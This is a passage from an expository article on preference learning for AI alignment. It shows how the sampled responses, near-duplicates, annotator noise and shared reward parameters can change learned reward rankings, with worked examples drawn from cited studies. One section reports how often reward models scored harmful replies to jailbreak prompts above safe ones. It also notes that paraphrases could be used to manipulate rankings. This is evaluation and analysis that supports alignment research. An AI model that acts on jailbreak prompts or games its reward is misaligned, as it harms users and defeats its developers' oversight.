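| 4 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | Third |

With more responses, we can choose a sampler that puts response 1 in any place except last. Response 1 is the Condorcet winner, so it scores above ½. The average of all the scores, weighted by the sampler, is always ½, so some other response must score lower than response 1.

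For some populations, no full-support sampler recovers the majority order. Chen and colleagues prove this with an example of four responses, and the following numbers work the same way. Each entry is the share of people who prefer the row response to the column response.

| | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | | | 0.6 |

Majorities rank the responses in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Let t be the combined share of responses 1 and 2 in the sample. The gap between 1 and 2 is 0.1t − 0.1(1 − t), so response 1 ranks above response 2 only if t is above one half. The gap between 3 and 4 is 0.1(1 − t) − 0.2t, so response 3 ranks above response 4 only if t is below one third. No sampler can meet both conditions, so none can reproduce the majority order.

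### Near-duplicates as a change of sampler

Developers can accidentally change the sampler because a language model often words the same answer in many ways. If annotators treat two wordings alike, the second adds no information about their preferences, but it changes how often the answer appears in the comparisons.

Suppose developers compare all responses in a set equally often. With only A and B, A ranks first because 60% of people prefer it. Adding one C makes C a third of the set, which puts B first. Adding two more copies of A or B reduces C's share to a fifth, and A and B tie. Adding a third copy puts A first again.

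Extra copies of B have the same effect as extra copies of A. With one A, four copies of B and one C, A scores 0.583 and B scores 0.567. Adding paraphrases of B helps A because A beats B in a direct comparison and is now compared with it more often. Someone who wanted B to win would do better to add paraphrases of C. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) argue for a method that near-duplicates do not affect, partly because it would protect against both deliberate manipulation of this kind and accidental duplication.

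Voting theory has a similar requirement, independence of clones, which Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987. A set of candidates are clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. Removing one clone should not change whether a candidate outside the set wins. B and C are clones because both groups of annotators rank them next to each other. Removing C changes the winner from B to A, so the example already violates the requirement. Yet B and C are not near-duplicates in the ordinary sense, because everyone prefers B to C.

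Procaccia and colleagues therefore use a definition based on similarity. They represent each response as a point in a space, for example by its embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. They assume that each annotator's values change gradually across this space, so that nearby responses have similar values for everyone. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of responses and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a new response within ε of an existing one has two effects:

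- the new response and the existing one receive rewards within δ of each other;
- the reward of every response already in the set changes by at most δ.

The requirement applies only when the observed win rates match those of the population, since with less data a near-duplicate may add useful information. The definition is stricter than Tideman's because it covers all the rewards, not just the winner.

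The ordinary fit fails this requirement even when the added response is an exact copy of another. In their example, 40% of people rank three responses a, b, c, 30% rank them c, a, b, and 30% rank them b, c, a. Each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with values of ln 100, ln 10 and 0 for their first, second and third choices. The table gives the average win rates before and after adding a copy of c.

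| Response | One copy of c | Two copies of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.530 | 0.510 |
| b | 0.500 | 0.535 |
| c | 0.470 | 0.478 |

Adding the copy of c moves first place from a to b. In direct comparisons, a beats b 64% of the time, but b beats c 64% of the time and a beats c only 45% of the time. By the threshold formula, b overtakes a once the share of c passes about 42%, and the copy raises that share from a third to a half. The copy is at distance zero from the original, so choosing a smaller ε cannot prevent the jump in the rewards.

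### Weighting responses by uniqueness

To remove this effect, Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by the fraction of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the set. They then multiply each pair's term in the loss by the product of the two responses' weights. A response with many close neighbours therefore counts for less than an isolated one.

They illustrate the weights with three corners of a unit square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of (1,1) at (0.9,1) reduces the weight of (1,1) to 0.025 and gives the new point 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, not much more than (1,1) had alone, and the weights of (0,0) and (1,0) fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

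In effect, the weights replace the sampler, and the rewards rank responses by their average win rate against a response drawn with probability proportional to its weight. Procaccia and colleagues also multiply each response's term in the penalty on large rewards by its weight, which avoids the distortion that an unweighted penalty causes when the sampler draws some responses more often than others.

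The weighted fit is provably robust to approximate clones. It can be interpreted as an approximation to comparing every possible response equally often, with each sampled response representing the region around it.

The rewards still depend on the set of alternatives. If C is a new answer and not a paraphrase, adding it to A and B puts B first whenever C's region takes up more than a fifth of the space. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on the choice of embedding, distance measure and reference space. Developers no longer have to remove duplicates, but they must decide which responses count as close. A large region of an embedding space may contain few sensible answers, and two nearby texts may differ in value. For example, adding "not" to an answer may make it false while moving it only a short way.

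Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". The language model gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. The researchers made two datasets, one with added near-duplicates, and trained small neural networks to predict rewards from the descriptions' embeddings. Under the ordinary fit, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward without the near-duplicates, but descriptions about art came first when they were included. Under the weighted fit, each topic's average reward was about the same in both datasets.

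The theory assumes many comparisons of every pair, but each description in this test had only one data point. The weighted method therefore worked in this case even though the conditions of the proof were not met. But the annotators were simulated, and Procaccia and colleagues say the test does not show how common near-duplicates are in practice. They add that a model's ordinary answers to this prompt might not divide so sharply by topic.

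Near-duplicates can cause a different failure when the reward model cannot set each reward separately. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) place a copy of one response a tiny distance from the original. Everyone slightly prefers the copy, but people disagree about every other pair. The comparison between the copy and the original adds almost the same amount to the loss whichever has the higher reward, so the disputed comparisons determine how the reward varies across the space. In this construction, the original ends up with a higher reward than the copy, even though everyone prefers the copy.

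Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this reversal can happen when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its parameters. The unanimity result above does not apply, because it assumes a separate adjustable reward for each response. The definition from Procaccia and colleagues does not rule out the reversal either, because it requires only that near-duplicates receive almost equal rewards, regardless of which is higher.

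### Two experiments with added responses

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when annotators choose from longer lists. One prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. When the reward was trained on pairs with one response from each model, and a large majority preferred GPT-4's, it correctly scored new GPT-4 responses higher. When it was trained on lists with one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, it scored GPT-3.5's responses higher, even though a large majority still preferred GPT-4's.

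The reward model in this experiment assumes Luce's property, that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Near-duplicates on a menu break this property. Xu and colleagues explain why with the words "dog", "cat" and "feline" as guesses at someone's favourite pet. If half of the people love dogs and half love cats, half still choose "dog" when "feline" is added to the list, and the cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline". A model that assumes Luce's property can fit these choices only by giving "dog" twice the odds of "cat".

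Suppose 70% of people prefer GPT-4's style and choose at random among its three responses. Each of these then receives 23.3% of the choices, and the GPT-3.5 response receives 30%. The fit puts GPT-3.5 ahead by 0.25, although a fit to pairs would put GPT-4 ahead by 0.85. The longer lists cause this reversal whenever the majority is below 75%.

No sampler could produce this mistake with pairs. If people are indifferent between two responses from the same model, a GPT-4 response does better than a GPT-3.5 response by 0.2 against every alternative, so D(z) is never negative. Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual method, which fits a reward to pairs and then trains the policy on that reward. Their experiment reveals a problem with longer lists, but it does not show that the sampler can reverse a ranking learned from pairs. They also report failures on ordinary pairs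 for two other training methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested how a third option affects rewards learned from pairs, using situations like their example with three colours. The people in that example have the same preferences as those in the earlier example, with blue as A, red as B and green as C. Without green, the reward for blue is 0.41 higher than the reward for red, and training at η = 10 makes blue about 58 times as likely as red if the two start with equal probability. When the three colours are sampled equally often, red ranks first, as B did.

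Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared standard RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains the policy on pairwise preferences without first reducing them to a single reward. In theory, without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, this method should choose blue with or without green, because a majority prefers blue to each of the other colours. They report that in controlled experiments Nash learning was more robust to irrelevant alternatives than standard RLHF and better at following the majority.

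In this comparison, the set of options changes, with green's share rising from zero to a third, but everyone's rankings stay the same. It is therefore closest to a test of sampler invariance.

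## How the sampled responses set the weight of each group

When groups of annotators have different tastes, the sampler affects how much each group counts. Two groups of equal size can have very unequal influence on which of two responses gets the higher reward, and a group with more influence over one pair may have less over another.

### Splitting the gap by group

Suppose a group g makes up a share w_g of the annotators, and its members all rank the responses in the same strict order. Within the group, a response's Borda score is the chance that the sampler draws something the group ranks lower, plus half the chance that it draws the response itself. If the group ranks y above y′, the responses it ranks below both add equally to the two scores and cancel. The difference is

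G_g = M_g + ½[μ(y) + μ(y′)],

where M_g is the sampler's total probability on the responses that the group places strictly between y and y′. The pooled gap S(y) − S(y′) is the sum of w_g G_g over the groups that prefer y, minus the same sum over the groups that prefer y′. The product w_g G_g is therefore the group's effective weight on this pair. In a plain majority vote, its weight would be w_g.

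In the earlier example, 60% of annotators rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A. The majority places nothing between A and B, so its G is (1 − c)/2, where c is C's share of the sample. The minority places C between them, so its G is c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2. Each minority annotator therefore counts (1 + c)/(1 − c) times as much as each majority annotator.

| Share of C | Minority member's weight relative to a majority member's | Majority's effective weight | Minority's effective weight | Higher reward |
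|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.270 | 0.220 | A |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.240 | 0.240 | Tie |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.267 | B |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.120 | 0.320 | B |

The tie comes at a share of 0.2 because each member of the minority then counts 1.5 times as much as a member of the majority, which offsets the majority being 1.5 times as large.

A group has more influence over a pair of responses when the sampler produces many responses that the group ranks between them, and less when the samples differ only in ways the group does not care about. A group's influence can therefore vary from pair to pair. Under uniform sampling, the minority has 57% of the total weight on A against B but only 25% on A against C, because the majority ranks B between A and C while the minority ranks nothing between them.

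A very small group can decide the order of two responses when a model produces many different ones. Suppose the two together make up 2% of the sample. A group that ranks all the other responses between them has a G of 0.99, while a group that ranks nothing between them has a G of 0.01. The first group then decides the order as long as it contains more than 1% of the annotators.

Annotators could exploit this because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, Borda's rule can reward people for misreporting their preferences. In the example, the majority could pretend to prefer C to B. Its reported ranking would then place C between A and B, as the minority's does. Everyone would count equally in the comparison of A and B, and A would win by 60 to 40 for any share of C.

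### Samples that vary only in what one group notices

A user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their religious faith, and others would want a secular one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that annotators cannot express a preference between two kinds of reply if the model hardly ever produces one of them. The weight formula implies that problems can arise even when the model produces both kinds.

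Suppose 60% of annotators judge replies by how well they address faith, and 40% by how much practical advice they contain. Reply F addresses faith well but offers little advice. Reply D offers a lot of advice but mentions faith only in passing. The model learned mostly from secular text, so 90% of its samples never mention faith. These samples contain varying amounts of advice, always more than F and less than D. F and D each make up 5% of the samples.

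The annotators who want advice place that 90% between the two replies, so their G is 0.95. Those who care about faith rank all of that 90% below both replies, so their G is 0.05. The effective weights of the two groups are 0.38 and 0.03, so D gets the higher reward although 60% of annotators prefer F. Recruiting more annotators who care about faith would put F ahead only if they made up more than 95% of the panel.

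Changing the samples would help. Suppose we replaced half of the secular replies with replies that address faith better than D but less well than F, and that contain less advice than either. Both groups would then have a G of 0.5, and F would win by 60 to 40.

The result does not depend on D's passing mention of faith. Without it, annotators who care about faith would be indifferent between D and the other secular replies. Their G would rise to 0.5 in the original sample, but D would still win, 0.38 to 0.30.

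There is evidence that models' samples are this narrow. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect different values. These values varied along two dimensions, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with economic and physical security, which the researchers call survival values, to concern with individual autonomy. In every country, people's choices varied widely on both dimensions.

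The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' English replies fell almost entirely on the secular and autonomy side, in a region that covered only 41% of the human preference scores. When a model produced four replies to a prompt at temperature 1, the set included a traditional reply 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Raising the temperature did not reliably widen the range of values. GPT-4o classified the replies and agreed with the researchers' own labels on 80–91% of test cases, so these percentages are approximate.

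In a further experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o label pairs of responses according to one value at a time and trained models on the labels. Each dataset reflected only one value, so no other group's preferences could outweigh it. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples still beat the original model only about half the time when judged on that value, compared with roughly 70–90% when the researchers deliberately varied the candidate responses. With unlimited data and a separate reward for each response, training could learn from rare differences between responses. In practice, a narrow sample can contain so little evidence of a preference that training misses it.

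Annotators can disagree even about similar samples. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many judgements on each pair of responses to the same open-ended question, and on some pairs the judgements were spread almost evenly across all the answer options. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) lists formatting among the reasons annotators disagree, along with personal taste and whether the model should have refused. If a model's samples differ mainly in layout, people with firm views on layout are likely to rank many of them between any two responses that differ in layout. These people would then have more influence over such a pair than people who choose based on content.

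### From utilities to percentiles

Siththaranjan and colleagues gave a more general form of this result in 2023, using each person's utilities. For annotator i, let F_i(u) be the share of sampled responses that i values below u, plus half the share that i values at exactly u. This is a cumulative distribution function, with ties split evenly. Then

S(y) = E[F_i(u_i(y))],

where the average is over annotators. They state it for uniform sampling, but the same reasoning covers any sampler, because F_i(u_i(y)) is just the chance that annotator i prefers y to a random draw. The learned reward therefore ranks responses by their average percentile among the samples, where average utility would be E[u_i(y)].

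Percentiles don't reflect how strongly a person feels. If someone's utilities all doubled, their percentiles would stay the same. The percentile gap between two responses depends on how many samples fall between them, so a given difference in utility counts for more where that person's utilities for the samples are close together. Suppose a person's utilities for the sampled responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An increase in utility from 0 to 1 raises the percentile from 50 to 84, but an increase from 3 to 4 raises it only from 99.87 to 99.997. Very good and very bad responses therefore have less influence on the reward than on average utility.

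Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly helps the majority but seriously harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

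A vote between the two kinds of content would produce the same outcome without the sampler, but the sampler can change it. If 80% of users have high incomes, each low-income student needs more than four times the influence of a high-income user for the group to prevail. The students would have that much if over 60% of the sampled replies described other kinds of aid, which they ranked between the two kinds of content and everyone else ranked below both. A sample made up of essay advice would give them no extra influence.

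### Detecting hidden disagreement

To find out where such conflicts exist, Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning. It gives each response a distribution of possible utilities in place of a single reward. In one version, this is a normal distribution with mean m(a) and standard deviation s(a), and the model assumes

P(a ≻ b) = Φ([m(a) − m(b)] / √[s(a)² + s(b)²]),

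where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Training chooses m and s to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. A second, categorical version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of utility levels. A wide distribution suggests that people, or the criteria they apply, differ over that response. This spread does not come from a shortage of data, and it can remain however many comparisons the developers collect.

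For a whole dataset, they compute

r² = Var[m(a)] / (Var[m(a)] + E[s(a)²]),

the fraction of the variation in utility that the responses themselves explain. A low value is a sign of hidden context.

One test of the method used HH-RLHF, which combines helpfulness and harmlessness labels. In the normal version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data, and 0.53 on the two combined. In the categorical version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53, and 0.41.

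They also measured how the mixture affects jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Each jailbreak prompt had one safe and one harmful response, and they recorded how often the reward model scored the harmful one higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with annotators about which of two responses to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

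| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, cautious | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

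The cautious versions score each response at the 1st percentile of its distribution. A helpful but harmful response has a wide distribution, which lowers its score. Both versions did slightly worse than the standard model when they used the mean instead, so the improvement came from penalising responses that the two criteria judged differently, not from learning a distribution by itself.

This makes the method useful for finding conflicts, but it cannot identify the groups behind them. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random error as a form of hidden context, so a wide distribution may reflect careless annotators. The method also treats the utilities of the two responses as independent draws, although one person's opinions of them are often related. It can detect only disagreements that show up in the sampled pairs. If the samples never vary in their treatment of faith, r² can be high even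 among annotators who disagree deeply about it.

### When annotators choose noisily

So far, each annotator has followed a fixed ranking. People are less predictable when two responses seem almost equally good. Suppose annotator i prefers y to z with probability

σ(β[u_i(y) − u_i(z)]),

where β is the choice sharpness. If β is large, the annotator nearly always picks the response they value more. If β is small, the choice is close to a coin flip.

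When β times the utility gap is small, σ(t) is approximately ½ + t/4. Annotator i's contribution to S(y) − S(y′) is then

Σ μ(z) {β[u_i(y) − u_i(z)]/4 − β[u_i(y′) − u_i(z)]/4} = (β/4)[u_i(y) − u_i(y′)].

The alternative z cancels out, so averaging over annotators gives β/4 times the difference in average utility, whatever the sampler. In this limit, the learned order therefore follows average utility.

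Suppose the majority in the example values A, B and C at 1, 0.2 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 1 and 0.6. Average utility is then 0.60 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.24 for C. The table shows A's advantage over B against each opponent, and the share of C at which B overtakes A.

| Choice sharpness β | Advantage against A or B | Advantage against C | Share of C at which B overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
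| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.009 | Never |
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.011 | Never |
| 2 | 0.047 | −0.014 | 77% |
| 5 | 0.092 | −0.176 | 34% |
| 20 | 0.100 | −0.389 | 20% |

When β is 1 or less, A ranks first under every sampler. At a β of 20, the example behaves almost as it did with fixed rankings, and a fifth of the sample is enough to reverse the order.

Noise makes the gaps hard to measure. At a β of 0.5, A leads B by only about 0.01. Even with 5,000 independent comparisons for each response, the typical sampling error in that gap would be as large as the gap. The limit also assumes that everyone is equally noisy. If groups have different values of β, each group's utilities count in proportion to its β, so a group with twice the β gets twice the weight for the same difference in utility.

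Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far choices depart from this limit when utilities lie between 0 and 1, and use the result to bound how much average utility training can lose. They compare the logistic curve's slope at zero, ¼, with its average slope from zero to the largest possible gap, [σ(β) − ½]/β. The average slope is 0.23 when β is 1 and 0.05 when β is 10. When β is 10, the better response already wins 99.3% of the time at a utility gap of 0.5, so doubling the gap barely raises that rate.

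They construct a population in which this loss of intensity is complete. A small minority values one response at 1 and every other response at 0. The majority values that response at 0 and every other response at the same tiny amount. The group sizes are chosen so that each response in any pair is chosen half the time, so every response has a Borda score of ½ under every sampler, even though at a β of 10 the minority's favourite has about five times the average utility of any other response.

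Noise alone can change which response DPO ranks highest. In the example from Shirali and colleagues with two groups and three responses, the average utilities are 4.5, 5 and 4. Under uniform sampling, DPO ranks the first response above the second when β is 1. When β is halved, DPO ranks the second response highest, which matches average utility.

To estimate how much the sampler matters for real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They divided respondents into Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party, estimated each group's utilities from its answers, and calculated the Borda order under different samplers. For 306 questions, or 20%, changing the sampler could alter the ranking, and for 136 it could alter the top answer. Starting from a uniform sampler, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability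 between options was enough to change the result for half of the questions that could change.

One question asked how likely people were to consider buying an electric vehicle. Uniform sampling ranked a compromise answer first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group and a different answer had the highest average utility. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability changed the Borda winner.

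These figures are a rough guide at best, because they are based on answers to a survey question rather than responses from a language model. The calculation also treats disagreement within each political group as noise around shared utilities. If members of a group actually hold firm but different views, it understates how consistently each member chooses.

### What average utility requires developers to know

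Unless utility gaps are small, anonymous comparisons are not enough to determine which response has the higher average utility. Consider two populations with a β of 1. In the first, 70% of people value y above y′ by 1, and 30% value y′ above y by 4. In the second, everybody values y above y′ by about 0.07. In both, y wins 51.7% of comparisons, but y′ has the higher average utility in the first population and y in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous choices if there are at least two responses and two types of annotator. Halpern and colleagues note that recovery would be possible if choice probabilities were linear in utility gaps, as they nearly are when gaps are small.

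Developers can learn how much utility gaps vary between people if they know which answers came from the same person. If they asked everyone the same question twice, and the two answers were independent given the person's utilities, 71% of people in the first population would choose the same response both times, compared with 50% in the second. Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO, but the result is still an approximation.

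The method recovers average utility exactly, assuming that the types are equally large and that every type labels each pair. If two types value y above y′ by d₁ and d₂, the odds that both choose y rather than both choosing y′ are e^(d₁ + d₂). The log-odds are therefore d₁ + d₂, which is twice the average gap. Developers need to know enough about their annotators to match labels across types, and the method uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Methods that use group labels in training are covered with the other remedies.

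### Group sizes, different pairs and unreliable answers

A group can also have too much or too little influence because its share of annotators differs from its share of users. If 40% of users belong to a group but only 10% of annotators do, w_g is too low. Developers can correct w_g by recruiting more annotators from that group or giving its labels more weight, but this leaves G_g unchanged, as the example about faith showed.

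Groups may also label different pairs. The formula assumes that each pair goes to a random annotator, so every group has the same share of the labels on every pair. Suppose the 40% group in the example with A, B and C labelled only comparisons between A and B. C would then lose every labelled comparison with A or B, and A would stay ahead of B however often the sampler drew C. The minority would no longer gain from comparisons with C, even though the sampler and the annotators' rankings had not changed.

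HH-RLHF has this feature because its helpfulness and harmlessness labels belong to different comparisons, so the jailbreak results above do not isolate the effect of the sampler. That effect would be hard to isolate in most datasets. According to Zhang and colleagues, HH-RLHF and PRISM have one annotator per prompt, so we cannot compare how two groups rank the same responses. Their dataset, Community Alignment, has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each.

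Annotators sometimes disagree for reasons other than different group preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no settled opinion, or understand a word such as "helpful" differently. Someone who answers at random treats every pair alike, which shrinks the gaps between responses but doesn't change their order. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators' answers leaned in particular directions. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. An apparent minority with strong influence could therefore partly result from how developers asked the question.

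### When a change in weight is a distortion

In the example, uniform sampling gives each minority member twice as much influence over A and B as each majority member. Whether this is a distortion depends on how much influence each should have.

If everyone should have an equal vote on each pair, A should rank above B by 60 to 40. Any positive share of C then gives the minority too much weight, and a share above one fifth puts B above A.

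Maximising average utility requires giving the minority more weight when it cares more, and ranking A first only if the minority's utility gap between A and B is less than 1.5 times the majority's. With fixed rankings, the learned reward weights the groups as if the ratio of the minority's gap to the majority's were (1 + c)/(1 − c), whatever its true value. Uniform sampling implies a ratio of 2. In the population used for the noise table the ratio is 1.25, which a sampler would match only if C made up one ninth of the sample. Since (1 + c)/(1 − c) is never below 1, no sampler can give the minority too little weight when the majority cares more.

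Some economists defend using the options in between as evidence of intensity. Maskin (2025), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's condition is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from responding to how strongly people feel. He proposes a weaker condition and shows that, together with several other common requirements, it leads to Borda's rule. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, explains the idea: the collective order of two candidates may depend on how many others each voter ranks between them, since a larger number suggests a stronger preference. (He also constructs three-candidate rules that meet the weaker condition and some other requirements but are far from Borda's.)

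This supports giving the minority more weight than its numerical share, since the minority places C between A and B and the majority does not. But it does not support doubling each minority member's weight at one sampling frequency and quadrupling it at another, since how often the model produces C is not evidence of anyone's feelings.

Average utility is open to dispute. Shirali and colleagues defend it partly by arguing that comparisons reveal only differences in utility. If adding a constant to one person's utilities must not affect the collective ranking, this excludes rules such as maximising the utility of the worst-off person and leaves only weighted sums. Equal weights then seem the natural choice, though Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might reasonably favour disadvantaged people. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme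 preferences could be dangerous, which is a reason not to treat every failure to reflect the strength of preferences as a fault.

A third standard is proportionality. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) groups people by their favourite response and requires that each response's probability under the policy be at least some fixed fraction of its group's share. In the example, a perfectly proportional policy would give A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never. By this standard, ranking A first and ranking B first are both wrong if training then puts nearly all the probability on the winner, because one group would decide almost everything. Kim and colleagues prove that unregularised RLHF, which always picks the response with the highest reward, fails even the weakest version of this requirement.

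If annotators follow fixed rankings, the three pairwise probabilities in the example are enough to work out what proportion of them favour each response. Everyone prefers B to C, so C is nobody's favourite, and the other two probabilities show that 60% favour A and 40% favour B. But Kim and colleagues show that pairwise probabilities do not always determine these proportions. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a, while half of a second population ranks them b, a, c and the other half c, a, b. Every pair is tied in both populations, but the favourites are a and c in the first and b and c in the second. Whichever sampler is used, no one can distinguish the two populations from anonymous pairwise comparisons.

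## Reward models that share parameters across responses

The sampler can change a ranking even when all annotators have the same tastes. In the derivations so far, each response's reward could be set separately. A real reward model computes all rewards from one set of parameters, so raising the reward of one response also changes the rewards of others. If no setting of the parameters fits every pair, minimising the loss tends to leave larger errors on the pairs that the sampler seldom draws.

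### A reward that depends only on length

Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long response, with lengths x of 0, 1 and 2. Every annotator values them at 0, 1 and 0 and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. The medium response wins 73% of its comparisons with either of the others, which each win half of their comparisons with each other. A model that gave each response its own reward would fit these choices exactly with rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and the sampler would make no difference.

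Now suppose that the reward model takes only length into account, so that r(y) = θx(y) and training can adjust only the slope θ. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss is the sum of the earlier derivatives for each response, each multiplied by that response's length:

dL/dθ = Σ x(y) μ(y) Σ μ(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

At θ = 0 all rewards are equal, so every σ is ½ and the inner sum is ½ − S(y). Let p be the chance that the medium response beats either of the others. Filling in the three lengths gives

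dL/dθ = −μ(medium) [p − ½] [μ(short) − μ(long)] at θ = 0.

The loss is convex in θ, so the best slope is positive exactly when this derivative is negative. As long as the sampler sometimes draws the medium response, that happens exactly when it produces more short responses than long ones. Comparisons between medium and short responses, which favour a positive slope, are then more common than comparisons between medium and long responses, which favour a negative one.

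| Short | Medium | Long | Fitted slope | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.56 | Long |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 | Long |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | Tie |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.13 | Short |

With the second sampler, training at η = 10 would multiply the odds of the long response over the short one by about 14, even though nobody prefers one to the other. More comparisons from the same sampler would not help, because the table already assumes unlimited data.

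A fit with separate rewards has to match the actual win rate of every response, while a fit with a single slope only has to match one length-weighted total. In the second row, the single-slope fit implies that the medium response beats the long one 47% of the time, but the actual rate is 73%. Its error is smaller on the more common comparison between medium and short, where it implies that medium wins 53% of the time and the actual rate is also 73%.

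The same calculation works for any set of responses and any single feature. The derivative at zero is minus the covariance, over the sampled responses, between the feature and the Borda score. A one-feature reward therefore learns a positive weight on the feature whenever this covariance is positive.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) places three responses at 0, 1 and 2 in the same way, and points out that a linear reward can produce only two of their six possible rankings, neither of which puts the middle response first. With squared length as a second feature, the reward 2x − x² equals 0, 1 and 0, so it fits exactly and the sampler no longer matters. In general, a linear reward can produce any ranking if the number of responses exceeds the number of features by at most one and the responses are not specially aligned, as three points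 on a line are. But a reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the responses it has to score far outnumber its features.

### Unanimous preferences under linear rewards

No linear reward could have ranked the medium response first, but Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that training can go wrong even when a suitable linear reward exists. They represent each response as a list of features and the reward as a weighted sum of those features. They also assume that each annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum of this kind, so any one annotator's weights would respect every unanimous preference.

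Training minimises a loss ℓ that depends on how far the losing response's reward exceeds the winner's. The theorem covers every ℓ that takes some value below ℓ(0) and is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing, which includes the logistic loss. For every such loss, there is a population in which everyone prefers one response to another but the fitted reward ranks them in the opposite order. This cannot happen when the responses' rewards share no parameters and annotators follow rankings.

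Ge and colleagues use six responses in their proof, and Hollender and Kraiczy show that four are enough. In the following version, 60% of annotators value a response at the sum of its two features, and 40% value it at the negative of its first feature. Every annotator always picks the response they value more. The sampler draws a and b with probability 1/3 each, and c and c′ with probability 1/6 each.

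| Response | Features | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.001, 0.002) | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.0003 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, and the two groups disagree about every other pair. The fitted weights are about 0.27 on the first feature and almost zero on the second. Since c′ has slightly less of the first feature than c, it gets a lower reward. As in the earlier near-duplicate construction, the disputed pairs determine the fit.

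The sampler determines the outcome of those disputes. If c and c′ together make up more than about half of the sample, with a and b still equally common, the second feature gets enough weight to rank c′ above c. With the same people, features and loss, the learned reward can therefore match or contradict a unanimous preference, depending on which responses the model generated.

Halpern and colleagues explain the failure by noting that the loss depends on how wide the margin between two responses is, as well as on whether their order is right. When responses share parameters, widening one margin also affects unrelated comparisons, which need not happen when each response has a separate reward. The fit favours directions in feature space along which many comparisons lie or responses differ greatly, and it can get a comparison in another direction wrong even when the preference is unanimous.

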